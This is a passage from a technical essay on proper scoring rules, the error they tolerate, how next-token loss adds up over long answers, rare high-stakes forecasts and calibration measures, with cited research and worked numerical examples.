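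For yes-or-no questions, the inequality also gives a version of the earlier limit that applies to the logarithmic rule. Each error above t causes a loss of more than 2t², so the share of questions with such errors is at most e/(2t²).

### From one token to a whole answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the divergence for whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, a result called the chain rule. An excess loss of 0.001 nats per token therefore adds up to 1 nat over a 1,000-token answer.

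To see how much error 1 nat of loss allows, suppose that at every token the model gives a probability of 0.001 to some mistake that correct answers never contain, and is otherwise perfect. Each token adds −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, to the loss. The table compares the share of answers with at least one mistake to the limit from Pinsker's inequality.

| Length in tokens | Total divergence in nats | Pinsker limit on total variation | Answers with a mistake |
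|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | none | 99.995% |

Above 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound larger than 1 on the total variation distance, which is uninformative because that distance can't exceed 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for this range. This inequality gives a bound of √(1 − exp(−divergence)), which is always below 1 but is 0.99998 at 10 nats.

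The model could also lose the whole nat on a single token. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the correct answer is 999 tokens of explanation followed by "no". A model that writes the explanation perfectly but gives "no" a probability of 37% loses 1 nat on the last token, because −ln 0.37 ≈ 1. Its average excess loss is again 0.001 nats per token, but it gives the wrong advice at the end of 63% of its answers.

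### Do small errors have to add up?

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model with a small average loss per word can still write long texts that go badly wrong. Its example is a hypothetical model that writes correctly at first but has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. The paper also measures how uncertain real models are about the next word. On human text, the early language model GPT-2 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words. On text it had generated itself, the figure rose to 61.2. The training loss does not directly penalize this rise, because it measures only predictions that follow human text.

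However, errors don't always grow with length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. If some setting of the model's weights reproduces the correct distribution exactly, then training on enough examples brings the whole-answer distribution close to the correct one, however long the answers are. This is consistent with the chain rule, because the excess loss per token must then be smaller for longer answers. If no setting is exactly right, training on next-token loss can produce a model whose error grows with length, even when a much better setting exists. The paper proves that every training objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness.

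Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a more optimistic result for recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time. Suppose a simple test flags k-token passages of the model's writing and of real text at rates that differ by a. A developer could use the test to adjust the model's probabilities and lower its loss by at least a²/(4k) nats per token. If a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by that much, no such test exists. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document, although their bound on the network's running time grows exponentially.

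To rule out a difference of 10 percentage points over 100 tokens, the loss must be within 0.1²/400 = 0.000025 nats per token of the larger network's loss, which is 40 times stricter than 0.001. Even then, a model could fail badly after an unusual prompt, because the difference a is an average over passages of real text.

### Rare questions with high stakes

In a test of 10,000 questions, suppose five are about whether a dam will fail, and all five dams are certain to fail. A forecaster that reports 0% for each has an excess Brier loss of 1 on each of those questions, which adds 0.0005 to its average. The logarithmic rule would give those five reports an infinite loss, but large errors can still have little effect on the average. If the forecaster instead gives each dam a 13.5% chance of failing, it loses 2 nats on each of the five questions, which adds only 0.001 nats to its average.

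An outcome can also be rare within a single question. Suppose the correct probability of a $1 billion disaster is 0.1% and the forecaster reports 0.02%. This misreport raises the expected loss by only 0.0008 nats, so a forecaster with a tolerance of 0.001 nats could make it on every such question. The expected damage is $1 million, but a client who trusts the report would calculate $200,000 and turn down a $500,000 precaution that would prevent the disaster.

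This problem arises in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which compares estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Under squared error, estimating half the true probability adds only a hundred-millionth as much to the loss for the rarest events as for the most common ones, so the more common events dominate the average. The paper weights each event so that the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity. The weights depend on the true probabilities, which can be known in an experiment but seldom in real forecasting.

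Some evidence suggests that language models make larger errors on rare cases. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used one language model to generate sentences with known probabilities and trained others on a million of them. The trained models underestimated the probability of new sentences, especially the rarest, and overestimated the probability of ungrammatical ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

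The training algorithm can add to the bias. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026), a small language model trained with Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, gave rare tokens less probability than their actual frequency. At an exact optimum of the loss, the probabilities would have matched the frequencies. These experiments show that errors on rare cases can all be in the same direction, but they measured words and sentences, so they don't show that a model would understate the risk of a dam failure.

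How much these large errors matter depends on how people use the forecasts. The essay *low stakes alignment* argues that good average performance is enough when no single decision matters much, because developers can keep retraining the model on its recent mistakes before those mistakes do lasting damage. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an assistant that is generally safe but recommends something catastrophic once. Retraining after such a failure is too late, and Parulekar and Liu point out that even very unlikely failures will eventually happen when enough people use a model. Developers can give more weight in training to questions where an error could be catastrophic, but they have to recognize those questions in advance.

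## Choosing among the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules

Multiplying a scoring rule by ten multiplies its curvature by ten, so a client can make any rule stricter by paying more per point. A fair comparison therefore requires a common scale, and the choice of scale affects which rule looks best. The rules can be scaled to have the same range between their best and worst scores, which fixes how much a forecaster can win or lose on a single answer. They can also be scaled so that a truthful forecaster earns the same amount on average under each rule.

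### A limited supply of curvature

Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster who is certain that an event will happen but reports 0 then loses at most one point, and so does a forecaster who is certain that it won't happen but reports 1. The misreport costs of these two lies are G(1) − G(0) − G′(0) and G(0) − G(1) + G′(1). Li and colleagues use the same two limits in their search for the best bounded rule. Adding them cancels the heights of the curve and leaves

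G′(1) − G′(0) ≤ 2.

For a smooth rule, the total rise in slope between p = 0 and p = 1 is the integral of the curvature, so

∫₀¹ G″(p) dp ≤ 2.

The interval has length 1, so the average curvature is at most 2. The quadratic rule, after adding one point to every score, runs from 0 to 1 and has a curvature of 2 everywhere. A rule in this range that curves more sharply at some probabilities must curve less sharply at others, so the quadratic rule has the largest possible minimum curvature. With a tolerance of 0.001, it leaves 3.2 percentage points of slack on each side of every belief, and any other smooth rule in this range leaves more somewhere.

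Scores under the spherical rule already range from 0 to 1. The rule's curvature falls from 2.83 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at certainty, and it exceeds the quadratic rule's curvature only for probabilities between about 0.25 and 0.75.

The logarithmic rule has no lower bound, so its scores fit into a finite range only if the client restricts the reports. If the client accepts reports from 0.01 to 0.99, the raw scores run from −4.61 to −0.01, and dividing them by the difference of 4.60 gives a range of 1. The curvature is then 0.87 at a probability of 0.5 and 22 at 0.01. It exceeds the quadratic rule's curvature below about 0.12 and above about 0.88.

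The table shows by how many percentage points a forecaster can overstate a probability before the expected loss from misreporting reaches 0.001 on this scale. The figures are calculated from the exact expected loss.

| Belief | Logarithmic (reports from 1% to 99%) | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Because of the uneven curvature, the loss from a misreport also depends on its direction. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared pairs of forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. The logarithmic rule gives the less confident forecast a better expected score, the spherical rule gives the more confident one a better expected score, and the quadratic rule gives both the same. For example, if the true probability is 0.80, reporting 0.90 lowers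 the expected score by 0.044 under the unscaled logarithmic rule, and reporting 0.70 lowers it by 0.026. Under the spherical rule, the losses are 0.0074 and 0.0105. The spherical rule therefore leaves more room to overstate certainty than to understate it.

The logarithmic rule's ranking depends heavily on the lowest permitted report. If the client accepts reports down to 0.001, the raw range grows to 6.91, the rescaled curvature at an even chance drops to 0.58, and the rule overtakes the quadratic rule only below about 0.08. As the limit approaches zero, so does the rescaled curvature at every fixed probability. Equalizing the range therefore lowers the logarithmic rule's curvature because of penalties that a good forecaster would hardly ever incur.

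*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) avoids this problem by matching the scores at two ordinary reports. Under all three rules, a forecaster gets the maximum score for giving 100% to the correct answer and zero for spreading the probability evenly. On that scale, the logarithmic rule has more curvature than the quadratic rule below a probability of about 0.24, twice the crossing point found with equal ranges. Neyman uses the same ratio between the two rules when he plots them together.

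### Paying an expert to flip coins

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) compares the rules at equal average payment to find which gives an expert the strongest incentive to do research before answering. The expert has to forecast the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's true probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Today, the expert can flip the coin any number of times at a cost of c per flip. After k heads in n flips, the expert's belief is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so after 7 heads in 10 flips it is 8/12, or 67%.

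*Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) presents each flip as a computer simulation of the next day's weather. Weather forecasters work in a similar way. They typically run between 5 and 100 simulations from slightly different starting conditions and base the chance of rain on the share that produce it. Each extra simulation takes computing time, which corresponds to the cost c of each extra flip.

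The common scale is set so that an expert who does no research and reports 50% gets zero, and one who knows every coin's bias exactly gets 1 on average. For the quadratic rule, the curve (p − ½)² averages 1/12 over all biases, so it is multiplied by 12, which gives a curvature of 24 everywhere. The logarithmic rule's curvature is 20.7 at an even chance and exceeds the quadratic rule's below a probability of about 0.31. The spherical rule's curvature is 27.1 at an even chance and 9.6 near certainty.

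A flip is worth making if the better forecast raises the expert's expected score by more than c. After n flips, one more changes the belief by an amount with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n². The expected score rises by half the curvature times that variance, or G″(p)p(1 − p)/(2n²). The expert stops when this gain has fallen to c, which happens after about

n ≈ √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c))

flips. The typical error of an estimate based on n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting the number of flips gives

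typical error ≈ (2c × p(1 − p)/G″(p))^(1/4).

The error therefore shrinks with the fourth root of the cost of a flip. Cutting that cost to a quarter only doubles the number of flips, which reduces the error by 29%. Halving the error would require cutting the cost to a sixteenth, or the client paying 16 times as much per point.

Averaging over all the coins leads to what Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg call the incentivization index:

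Ind = ∫₀¹ (p(1 − p)/G″(p))^(1/4) dp.

They proved that as c approaches zero, the expert's average error approaches 0.95 × c^(1/4) × Ind, where Ind is the rule's index, so a lower index means a more accurate expert. The index is 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, 0.279 for the quadratic and 0.296 for the spherical. They also found the rule with the lowest possible index, 0.253. It has only about half the quadratic rule's curvature near an even chance, but its curvature rises even faster than the logarithmic rule's near zero. Like the logarithmic rule, it gives a score of minus infinity to a forecaster who reports zero for something that happens.

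The quadratic rule's error is only 7% larger than the logarithmic rule's. But error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the payment, so to match the logarithmic rule's accuracy, a client would have to pay about a third more with the quadratic rule and about two-thirds more with the spherical rule.

The difference also follows from the formula for n. Under the logarithmic rule, p(1 − p) cancels against the curvature, so the expert flips every coin about equally often, roughly 160 times at a cost of 0.0001 per flip. Under the quadratic rule, at the same cost, the expert would flip a fair coin about 170 times but a coin with a 5% chance of heads only about 75 times.

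Since the theorem covers only very small costs, Neyman and colleagues also simulated the expert's behavior at larger ones. The table shows some of their results, with costs as a fraction of the average payment to a perfectly informed expert and errors in percentage points.

| Rule | Flips at cost 0.01 | Error at cost 0.01 | Flips at cost 0.0001 | Error at cost 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 12.0 | 8.5 | 134.6 | 2.65 |
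| Logarithmic | 13.3 | 8.2 | 157.1 | 2.48 |
| Lowest index | 15.3 | 8.0 | 192.6 | 2.41 |

When each flip costs 0.0001, the expert buys 43% more flips under the rule with the lowest index than under the quadratic rule, but the average error is only 9% smaller.

### When large errors matter more

The average error counts one error of 10 points the same as two errors of 5 points. A client who especially wants to avoid large errors could instead average the square of the error, or a higher power. Neyman and colleagues repeated the analysis for powers up to 512 and found the best rule for each. The table compares the three common rules with the best rule for the same power, which would score 1. Higher scores are better.

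| Power of the error | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.968 |
| 16 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| 64 | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.995 |

The ranking eventually reverses because very high powers make the comparison depend almost entirely on the coins with the largest errors. Under the logarithmic rule, those are the nearly fair coins, where its curvature is lowest and the spherical rule's is highest. The reversal would matter only to a client with unusual preferences, since at the eighth power, where the quadratic rule first comes out ahead in the table, an error twice as large counts 256 times as much. For a client who uses the ordinary squared error, the logarithmic rule is still the best choice in this model.

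### Limits of the coin-flip model

The ranking assumes that all biases are equally likely, which means that half of the coins have a bias between 25% and 75%, and only 2% have one within a percentage point of 0% or 100%. A client who mostly asks about rare events would need to weight the integral differently and recalculate the average payment. The index also measures errors in percentage points, so an estimate of 2% for a 1% risk counts as no worse than an estimate of 51% for an even chance.

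The theorem also doesn't specify how small the cost has to be for the index to rank two rules correctly. At a cost of 0.03, experts in the simulation had an average error of 10.9 points under the logarithmic rule and 11.1 under the rule that the index ranks best. The reversal is small, and the index ranked the rules correctly at all the lower costs that Neyman and colleagues tried.

The model also assumes that the expert is perfectly honest. The index measures how much research a rule encourages, while the slack concerns what a forecaster can report afterwards. Both depend on the curvature, but the slack is more sensitive to it. Quadrupling the curvature at some probability halves the slack there but reduces the expert's typical error by only 29%.

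### Exaggerating a rare risk

The rules differ most for rare events. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of an accident is 0.001 but reports 0.01, exaggerating the risk tenfold. The expected loss is 0.009² ≈ 0.00008 under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, it is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067,

which is 83 times as much. Some of this gap comes from the larger range of the logarithmic rule. If the client accepts reports from 0.001 to 0.999 and rescales the logarithmic scores to a range of 1, the loss falls to 0.00098. At $1,000 per point, the exaggeration then costs the forecaster 98 cents under the logarithmic rule, 8 cents under the quadratic rule and 4 cents under the spherical rule.

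Whether a client should want the heavier penalty depends on the stakes. An insurer covering a loss of $1 million would overprice the policy by $9,000 if it used a probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, or 50.9% instead of 50%. The quadratic rule penalizes both misreports equally, which is reasonable when the possible losses are the same. But people seldom ask about one-in-a-thousand risks unless the potential damage is very large. If the rare accident would cost $100 million, reporting 1% instead of 0.1% would overprice the policy by $900,000, and the forecaster would still lose only 8 cents under the quadratic rule.

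The three common rules treat an event and its opposite alike, which may not suit a client worried about disasters. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, suggests an asymmetric rule for forecasting earthquakes. The score is 1 − q, plus ln q if an earthquake happens. A truthful forecaster's expected score is 1 − p + p ln p, and its curvature (second derivative) is 1/p. For small probabilities, this is almost the same as under the logarithmic rule, but near p = 1 it falls to 1 instead of rising without limit. Raising the report from one in a million to one in ten reduces the 1 − q term by almost a tenth, but if an earthquake then happens, the logarithmic penalty is 2.3 instead of 13.8.

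### The case against the logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule's high curvature near zero comes with unbounded penalties. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, note the objection that a single forecast of zero for something that happens permanently ruins a forecaster's average. Less extreme reports can also dominate an average. A report of one in a million for an event that happens scores −13.8, and a report of one in a billion scores −20.7. This 6.9-point difference is as large as the one between reporting 100% and 0.1%, although few people could explain what evidence would justify one tiny probability over the other.

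Clients also can't settle an infinite loss. They can refuse reports below some minimum, such as 0.01, but this removes the logarithmic rule's main advantage at the probabilities where it matters most. A forecaster who believes 0.001 then does best by reporting 0.01, and so does one who believes 0.000001, because the expected-score curve is a straight line between 0 and 0.01. A client who wanted a precise estimate of a small risk learns only that the forecaster puts it at 1% or less. Setting the minimum much lower restores the precision, but if the range of payments is fixed, it reduces the curvature everywhere else.

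Some writers do not consider unlimited penalties a defect. MacKay compares a forecaster who gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The analogy suits forecasts used to place large bets, but it is less convincing for a student who misread an exam question, or for a forecaster whose client will average the forecast with many others.

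### Arguments for the quadratic rule

*Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) showed that four desirable properties together determine the quadratic rule, except for its scale and starting point. Bickel describes one of them, neutrality, which requires the expected loss from misreporting to stay the same when the belief and the report are swapped. The logarithmic rule is not neutral. Its expected loss is 0.0067 for a belief of 0.001 and a report of 0.01, but 0.014 when the two are swapped. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss is 0.00008 in both cases.

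Selten had in mind comparing theories that predict how people will behave in an experiment. Neutrality is attractive there because nobody knows which theory is right, so it seems fair that each should lose equally if the other is true. It is less attractive when one mistake does more harm than the other. Someone who reports a risk of 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 may leave people unprotected, and a client could reasonably want the rule to penalize that more than a false alarm.

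Li and colleagues' argument for the quadratic rule applies when the client doesn't know the expert's initial belief. A client who does know it can tailor the V-shaped rule described earlier to it, and the quadratic rule can be much worse than that tailored rule. With all scores between 0 and 1, if the tailored rule would raise the expected score of an expert who does the research by 0.1, the quadratic rule guarantees an increase of only 0.01. But if the client doesn't know the initial belief, no single rule can guarantee more than 32 times the increase that the quadratic rule guarantees. That factor is too large to be very reassuring in practice, but the result fits the argument about the supply of curvature, because spreading the curvature evenly protects against the worst case when the client can't predict where the beliefs will lie.

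### Arguments for the logarithmic rule

Bickel's first argument concerns questions with more than two possible answers. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana in a football match. One person had given probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for a Brazil win, draw and loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. With MacKay's version of the Brier score, which halves the sum of the squared errors, they get −0.19 and −0.20. The second person gave the correct outcome a higher probability but scored worse because of how they divided the remaining probability. This can't happen under the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred.

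Bickel tested how often such cases arise, using five years of exams from a decision analysis course at Stanford University. The 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each question, and the instructors had graded them with the logarithmic rule. Bickel rescored the answers with the quadratic and spherical rules. On one question, more than a quarter of the class would have been in a pair where one student gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other but scored no better, which instructors would have found hard to defend. This cannot happen on yes-or-no questions, because all three rules rank the answers to a single question identically.

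The logarithmic rule also fits Bayes' theorem. If one forecaster gives 80% to something that happens and another gives 40%, the odds in favor of the first should double, and their logarithmic scores differ by ln 2, the logarithm of that factor. The sum of these differences over many questions measures how strongly the evidence favors one forecaster, provided that the probabilities take account of earlier outcomes.

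Finally, Bickel considered forecasters who dislike risk. They have a reason to move their reports toward 50%, because this brings the two possible scores closer together. In Bickel's formula, the size of the shift depends on the gap between the two scores relative to the forecaster's risk tolerance. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and has a risk tolerance ten times the prize for a perfect answer. On Bickel's scale, the forecaster's best report is then below 80% by 2.9 percentage points under the logarithmic rule, 3.6 under the quadratic rule and 3.8 under the spherical rule.

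The logarithmic rule also has the highest curvature, 0.80 on this scale, but that isn't why it does best here. Higher curvature increases both the expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting and how much they can reduce the risk by doing so. For small stakes these two effects cancel, so only the gap between the scores matters. The logarithmic rule has the smallest gap for reports between 50% and about 88%. Above that, the spherical rule has the smallest gap, and above about 90% the quadratic rule's gap is also smaller than the logarithmic rule's.

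These shifts are modest even though the stakes in the example are large. According to Bickel, someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 would shift a yes-or-no forecast by less than 3 percentage points if the multiplier on the logarithmic score is below $1,400.

### Arguments for the spherical rule

The spherical rule has fewer advocates. MacKay suggests that it might suit finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased, because its curvature is highest in the middle. But when the spherical and quadratic rules have equal ranges, the spherical rule has only 41% more curvature at an even chance. Because slack varies inversely with the square root of curvature, the spherical rule's slack is only 16% narrower there, and it is up to 41% wider near certainty.

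In 1983 Daniel Friedman proposed another criterion, effectiveness, which requires that a report closer to the belief, by some measure of distance, always have a higher expected score. As Bickel recounts, Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical rules are effective and conjectured that the logarithmic rule is not. Robert Nau replied that effectiveness adds little that a client would have reason to care about. Even if Friedman is right, effectiveness gives no reason to choose between the spherical and quadratic rules.

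### Does the choice change who looks best?

Researchers have often found that the three rules rank forecasters in nearly the same order. When Bickel added up the Stanford students' scores over whole exams, the rank correlation between the quadratic and logarithmic rules was 0.991, where 1 means identical rankings.

Merkle and Steyvers found much less agreement. Among ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events, the rank correlation between the Brier and logarithmic scores was only 0.15. The person ranked third by the Brier score came last under the logarithmic score, having made extreme forecasts that sometimes turned out wrong. The person ranked fourth by the Brier score came first under the logarithmic score.

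With only ten people, a few changes can greatly affect the correlation, and several of the Brier scores were almost tied. But the biggest change is in the direction one would expect from the curvature. Forecasters who avoid extreme reports will look similar under all three rules, while a few confident mistakes can decide the ranking under the logarithmic rule. Merkle and Steyvers conclude that clients should choose a rule to suit the subject. In their data, for instance, one of the two outcomes always meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict, and a client might want to give more weight to forecasts that missed such a change.

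### What no choice of rule can change

Merkle and Steyvers also show what happens when a client concentrates the curvature. They use the beta family of rules, in which the client sets the curvature directly by choosing two numbers, α and β:

G″(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives the logarithmic rule, and setting both to 1 gives the quadratic rule at half its usual size. With α = 30 and β = 90, almost all of the curvature lies between 0.15 and 0.35. The rule is still strictly proper, but a forecaster who always reports 85% gets practically the same scores as one who always reports 50%. Merkle and Steyvers call such a rule "practically non-strict".

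A client who wants very little slack at one probability therefore has to accept more elsewhere. Narrowing the slack to a tenth of the quadratic rule's takes 100 times that rule's curvature, which comes to 200. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a curvature of 200 over an interval one percentage point wide uses up the total supply of 2, leaving no curvature outside the interval.

The differences among the three common rules are much smaller. With equal ranges and a tolerance of 0.001, a forecaster who believes 50% can overstate the probability by 2.7 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the rule. A forecaster who believes 1% can overstate it by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The choice of rule can also affect how training corrects errors and how easily a test detects them. But under all three, the expected loss grows with the square of a small misreport.

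## Estimating the slack in a trained forecaster

A client can guess an expert's tolerance by asking how small a payment the expert would ignore. A trained model has no such threshold, but training stops with some excess loss remaining, which can be used in place of the tolerance. If a model's average Brier loss is 0.001 above the minimum possible, its typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is 3.2 percentage points. The excess is hard to measure because a score combines it with the unpredictability of the events, and only the total is visible.

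### Why a score doesn't reveal the excess loss

Suppose a model reports 70% on each of 1,000 questions, and 700 of the events happen. Its average Brier loss is 0.21. The table shows three situations that would produce these results.

| What the model's inputs support | Lowest possible loss | Excess loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0.21 | 0 | 0 points |
| 90% on half of the questions, 50% on the rest | 0.17 | 0.04 | 20 points |
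| Certainty on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 46 points |

The lowest possible loss also depends on how much computation the developer assumes is available to the forecaster. *Beyond Binary Rewards* notes that once a language model has written an answer, the probability that it is right is strictly 0 or 1. A model with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. A developer will therefore find a larger excess loss when comparing the model with an unlimited reasoner than when comparing it with the best model of the same size.

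Scores do give an upper and a lower limit. A perfect forecaster's loss can't be negative, so the excess loss is at most the observed loss. The best of the five models that Turtel and colleagues trained had a Brier loss of 0.1648, so its typical error could be as large as 41 percentage points, which is a very loose limit.

The lower limit is more useful. When two models answer the same questions from the same inputs, the unpredictable part of their loss cancels, so the worse model's excess loss is at least the gap between their scores. The worst of the five models scored 0.0083 worse than the best, so, luck aside, its typical error was at least 9 points. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench, which scores language models and people on questions about future events, can likewise show that one forecaster is worse than another, but not how far the best one is from the correct probabilities.

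### Questions with a known probability

Developers can avoid the problem by asking questions whose correct probability they can calculate. Suppose a model reports 17%, 24% and 52% for events with probabilities of 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2. The average squared error is 0.00017, and its square root gives a typical error of 1.3 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require any outcomes, because the developer compares each report with the correct probability.

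Dice problems test arithmetic more than judgment, but a developer can make the questions more realistic. For example, a simulated factory might have faults in 20% of its machines, with an alarm that sounds for 90% of the faulty machines and 10% of the others. If the model reads an invented inspection report that mentions an alarm, the correct probability of a fault is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. LeBrun and colleagues' experiment with artificial sentences used the same idea.

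Results from this method may not carry over to real forecasts. In the factory example, the inspection report contains everything relevant, and the developer knows exactly how reliable the alarm is. A forecaster of elections or wars has to decide which evidence matters and how far to trust it. A model could be accurate to within one percentage point on the invented cases and still be off by 20 points on real ones.

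### What adjusting the reports can reveal

For real questions, a developer can check whether events that the model calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. A forecaster whose reports match the observed frequencies in this way is calibrated. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that the average loss under every proper scoring rule is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. If r is the frequency of the event among all questions that received the report q, then for the Brier score

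average loss = average of (q − r)² + average of r(1 − r).

Suppose a model reports 90% on 100 questions, of which 80 events happen, and 60% on another 100, of which 60 happen. Its calibration score is (0.01 + 0)/2 = 0.005, and its refinement score is (0.16 + 0.24)/2 = 0.20. The developer could remove the 0.005 by changing every report of 90% to 80%. Since this requires no new information about the events, the excess loss is at least 0.005.

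Few questions share exactly the same report, so r is hard to measure. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, deal with this by allowing only gradual adjustments. An adjustment adds η(q) to each report q, and it is gradual if the amounts added to any two reports differ by no more than the reports do. For instance, a developer who adds 3 points to reports of 60% can add between 1 and 5 points to reports of 62%.

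The post-processing gap is the most that a gradual adjustment can lower the average Brier loss, provided that the adjusted reports stay between 0 and 1:

gap = average of (y − q)² − lowest possible average of (y − q − η(q))².

The smooth calibration error measures the same fault on a different scale. It is the highest possible average of (y − q)η(q), where η again changes gradually and lies between −1 and 1. In betting terms, a gambler sees only the report q and can buy or sell, at price q, up to one contract that pays 1 if the event happens. If the reports are calibrated, no strategy makes money on average. The smooth calibration error is the most the gambler can win per question, on average, when the amount traded must change gradually with the price.

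Błasiok and colleagues proved that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

In the proof, adjusting each report q by η(q) lowers the average loss by twice the average of (y − q)η(q), minus the average of η(q)². The average of (y − q)η(q) is at most β, the gambler's best average winnings, and the subtracted term can't be negative, so the gap is at most twice the smooth calibration error. For the other inequality, adjusting each report by β times the gambler's best bet lowers the average loss by at least 2β² − β² = β².

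The term on the left is squared because a small misreport raises the expected Brier loss by the square of its size. A model that always reports 60% for events that happen half the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.10 but a gap of only 0.01. If the gap is 0.001, the smooth calibration error can be as high as 0.032. To guarantee an error below 0.01, a developer has to show that no gradual adjustment improves the Brier loss by more than 0.0001.

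The definition of the gap has to change for the logarithmic rule. Suppose a model reports almost 0% for events with a 10% chance and almost 100% for events with a 90% chance. As the reports approach 0 and 1, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the logarithmic loss that an adjustment could remove grows without limit. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define the gap using adjustments to the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), of at most 4 in either direction. The smooth calibration error is then at most the square root of half the gap, so a gap of 0.001 nats means an error of at most about 0.022.

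### Errors that adjustments miss

A small post-processing gap limits only the errors that the developer could correct from the report alone. The model that always reports 70% has a gap of zero in all three rows of the first table, including the one where its typical error is 46 points, because any adjustment would change all 1,000 reports by the same amount and make them worse.

Gradual adjustments also miss some errors that a cruder correction would fix. Suppose a model reports 49% for events that never happen and 51% for events that always happen. Changing the reports to 0% and 100% would make them perfect, so the excess loss is the model's entire loss, 0.2401. But a gradual adjustment can at most double the distance between the two reports, moving them to 48% and 52%. The post-processing gap is therefore 0.0097, and the smooth calibration error is 0.0049.

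This weakness is accepted because the usual alternative, sorting the reports into bins, can give a very different measured error when the reports hardly change. In the last example, a boundary at 50% puts the two kinds of event in different bins and reveals an average error of 49 points. If the model moved all its reports to exactly 50%, they would share one bin and the measured error would be zero.

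The difference between calibration and accuracy also matters for decisions. Foster and Hart show that every decision under uncertainty has its own proper scoring rule, and the calibration score under this rule is exactly what people lose by taking the forecasts at face value. A farmer who waters the crops whenever the reported chance of rain is below 50% might do better with a threshold of 60%, but not if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Even then, the farmer might do much better with a forecaster who could tell the wet days from the dry ones.

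Good calibration under the quadratic rule carries over to other bounded proper rules. Foster and Hart proved that the calibration score under any such rule is at most a constant times the square root of the quadratic one. But the ranking of models by refinement, the part of the loss that adjustments can't remove, may depend on the rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other under the quadratic rule but worse under the spherical rule.

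### When training produces calibrated reports

A model trained to minimize a strictly proper loss can still be miscalibrated, because it may not be able to represent the necessary correction. Błasiok and colleagues demonstrate this with logistic regression, whose log-odds must be a linear function of its input. In their example, half of the cases have y = 0 and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have y = 1 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The correct probability that y = 1 is 50% for any input between −1 and 1. The best logistic curve rises from about 19% to 81% between those points, because it also has to fit the cases outside that range.

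A large neural network can represent many more corrections. If a gradual adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, the developer could add a few layers that perform it, or further training might find it. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why many modern networks are well calibrated, although they describe the connection to real training as heuristic. Their explanation also requires low loss on new cases, not just on the training data. They attribute the poor calibration of earlier image classifiers to small datasets, on which the networks fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse on new ones.

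Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, proved a version for a standard training method. The method adds a penalty to the average Brier loss, equal to a constant λ times the squared size of the fitted function. On the training data,

smooth calibration error ≤ √(λ + optimization error).

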